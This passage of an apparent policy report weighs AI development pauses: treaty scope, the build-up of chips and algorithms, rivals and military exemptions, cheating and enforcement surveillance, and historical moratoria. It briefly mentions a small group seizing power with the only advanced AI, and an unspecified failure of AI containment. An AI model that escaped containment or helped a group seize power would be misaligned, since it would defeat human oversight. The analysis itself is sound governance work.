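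A government can hold back all the companies in its territory at once. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is only slightly longer than a leading company could pause by itself before losing its lead. The government could keep the pause in force after that, but the case for it would be weaker because the most advanced AI would then be in another country.

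If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop anyone else, Scher and colleagues expect that the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. Only a treaty that nearly every country obeyed could last for decades. It is therefore the only kind of pause that would suit someone who thinks safety research needs decades, but it is also the most likely to last longer than needed, because no one outside it would be left to continue development.

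Bostrom also considers a smaller agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, neither could pause alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Such a pause would come late in development and require only modest trust. Inspectors would still have to be ready beforehand, which is a good argument for the off switch that Barnett and Scher propose.

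### The build-up of chips and algorithms

If governments stop large training runs while companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, developers can use all the extra chips and better algorithms at once when the pause ends. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI may then improve abruptly, leaving researchers little time to study one system before the next arrives. Society will also have had no practice with the weaker systems in between.

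*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post from December 2023, illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI, followed by a sudden return to trend. It looks for the same pattern in other technologies and finds none. Commenters examined one possible exception, the treaties that stopped the great powers from building most new battleships between 1922 and 1936. Tonnage figures seem to show that the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, caught up afterwards, but no other great power's did.

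This is weak evidence either way. The American navy grew because of a world war as well as the end of the treaties. Most technologies also improve more slowly than computing, so we may learn little from their history about what would build up during a pause in AI.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* splits the worry into two claims: that researchers make most of their progress on alignment by studying models close to superhuman, and that progress after a pause would be so fast that safety research would end up further behind than if nobody had paused. The post disputes the second claim because it requires a side effect of the pause, faster progress afterward, to outweigh the main effect, which is to give researchers more time. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the main effect is larger, but whether it is depends on how much progress developers can store up during the pause.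 *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, in which developers either resume at their old pace or return at once to where they would have been, and places the truth somewhere between them.

The earlier example can show where a pause starts to do harm. Suppose again that AGI is four years of normal progress away, and that society pauses now for four years. Some share of normal progress builds up during the pause, and developers use it all on the day the pause ends:

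| Share of normal progress stored up | AGI arrives in | Time with nearly finished systems | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 years | 2 years | 29% |
| Pause, 0% | 8 years | 2 years | 24% |
| Pause, 50% | 6 years | 2 years | 26% |
| Pause, 75% | 5 years | 1 year | 33% |
| Pause, 100% | 4 years | None | 41% |

A pause makes the launch safer if less than about 61% of normal progress builds up during the pause. Above that level, researchers lose more from having less time with nearly finished systems than they gain from two extra years with weak ones. If all of it builds up, AGI arrives on the same day as it would have without a pause and is considerably more dangerous.

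If algorithms and computing power each account for half of normal progress, a ban on large training runs alone could come close to the bottom row. If the ban also stopped either algorithm research or the growth in chips, only about 50% of normal progress would build up, and the pause would help. Scher and colleagues propose to restrict both, so a supporter of their plan can fairly reply that the build-up argument is about badly designed pauses.

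It still matters for the pauses that governments are most likely to adopt. These would limit training rather than research, since a limit on training is much easier to pass. Chip factories would probably stay busy even if nobody trained a larger model, because people use existing AI so much. Algorithms might improve more slowly, since researchers could no longer test their ideas in the largest training runs, and more slowly still if the rules also stopped them from using AI to do the research.

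A pause can also be too short to do this harm. If the pause in the example lasted two years and everything built up during it, developers would skip the next two years of weak systems and still have two years with nearly finished ones. The launch risk would be 29%, the same as without a pause. Chips also build up during a late pause, and the danger is that developers then use them to rush the AGI's successor.

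### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause that binds only some developers may let more reckless ones take the lead. Suppose the leading developer could launch today at a 20% risk, or work for another year and launch at 16%, while a less careful rival would launch at 30%. If the rival has more than a 29% chance of launching first, the leader's pause increases the danger. That threshold is higher if the rival is nearly as careful as the leader, and a leader whose rivals are more than a year behind can take the extra year without being overtaken. This is a good objection to long pauses by a single company or country, but a much weaker one to a pause shorter than the leader's lead.

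A pause can also push AI research into the armed forces. Governments often exempt national security from their rules, as the European Union's AI Act does. Bostrom expects that a pause with such an exemption would shift AI research towards destructive uses, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill in alignment. A small group in control of the only advanced AI could also use it to seize power. Governments could avoid this by leaving out the exemption, but they would then have to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres.

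States that sign a treaty may cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it for nearly two decades. AI is easier to monitor at present, because training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Earlier in this report, an agreement between two equal states held if each had about a 24% chance of catching the other in time. Inspectors could plausibly manage that today, but it would be much harder once a dangerous system needed only a few dozen chips. Even when nobody cheats, a mistaken accusation may start the conflict that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

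### How much control enforcement needs

A government that enforces a pause needs the power to inspect computers and restrict research, and it could use those powers for other purposes. Bostrom fears that a strict worldwide regime might drift towards totalitarianism. Some of his critics answer that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian.

The comparison with uranium enrichment is fair for a short pause, which would mostly involve large data centres owned by a few companies. It becomes less accurate over time because AI gets easier to train every year, while uranium doesn't get easier to enrich. To keep the same systems out of reach, inspectors would have to move from data centres to small offices and eventually to home computers, unless the ban on research stopped algorithms from improving. Enforcing that ban would require monitoring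 people instead of machines.

Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, and that of a US government race to build superintelligence as high. The powers states would need to enforce a halt should therefore be compared partly with the powers they would gain from AI itself. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner complete control has less reason to object to inspectors. But a thirty-year pause would need far more surveillance than a two-year one, so a person could easily support the shorter pause and oppose the longer.

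### Whether temporary pauses end

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous or controversial work before:

| Moratorium | Planned length | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Until a conference | 7 months | Scientists agreed on rules for containment |
| Making bird flu more transmissible, 2012–13 | 60 days | 1 year | Researchers decided that governments had had time to respond |
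| US funding for gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS, 2014–17 | Until a review was complete | 3 years 2 months | The government adopted a review process |
| New battleships, 1922–36 | 10 years | About 15 years | Japan withdrew from the treaties |
| Commercial whaling, since 1986 | Review by 1990 | 40 years so far | It hasn't |

In 1974, biologists working with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, feared that they might accidentally create a new disease. They asked colleagues to stop some experiments, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 2014, the US government paused gain-of-function research that gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The pause covered only federally funded work, so laboratories with other funds could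 continue.

In all three biological cases, the halt ended once someone had written rules or been given time to write them, and nobody first had to prove that the work was safe. This makes it unlikely that a pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose, which ends when a regulator has rules and a review process, would last forever. But it offers less reassurance that AI work would be safe when it resumed. The biologists at Asilomar could rely on sealed laboratories and on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, while AI developers have no containment they can trust as much, as OpenAI found in the summer.

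Whaling shows that a pause with a review date can become permanent. Countries that opposed whaling altogether came to see the moratorium as a victory worth keeping, whatever the state of the whale population. Norway and Japan hunt whales commercially anyway, so the moratorium has also failed to stop the countries that most wanted to continue. Bostrom expects something similar with AI, where a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for technical reasons.

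Bostrom also describes how a pause might go on indefinitely though nobody wanted it to. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may put it off for a minute, then do the same a minute later. People may likewise favour launching AGI in principle but always prefer next year to today. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait 20 years. Their successors 20 years later will have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

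Chips and algorithms that build up during a pause could make the problem worse. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points out that the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities when it ends, which gives a government more reason to extend it again.

A government could avoid the jump by lifting the limit in steps. If it let the largest permitted training run grow tenfold a year, for example, developers would need four years to use a ten-thousandfold backlog, and researchers could study the systems at each stage. The inspectors would have to stay for those four years, and developers with idle chips would press to go faster. But officials could reverse each small step, which might make them more willing to begin.
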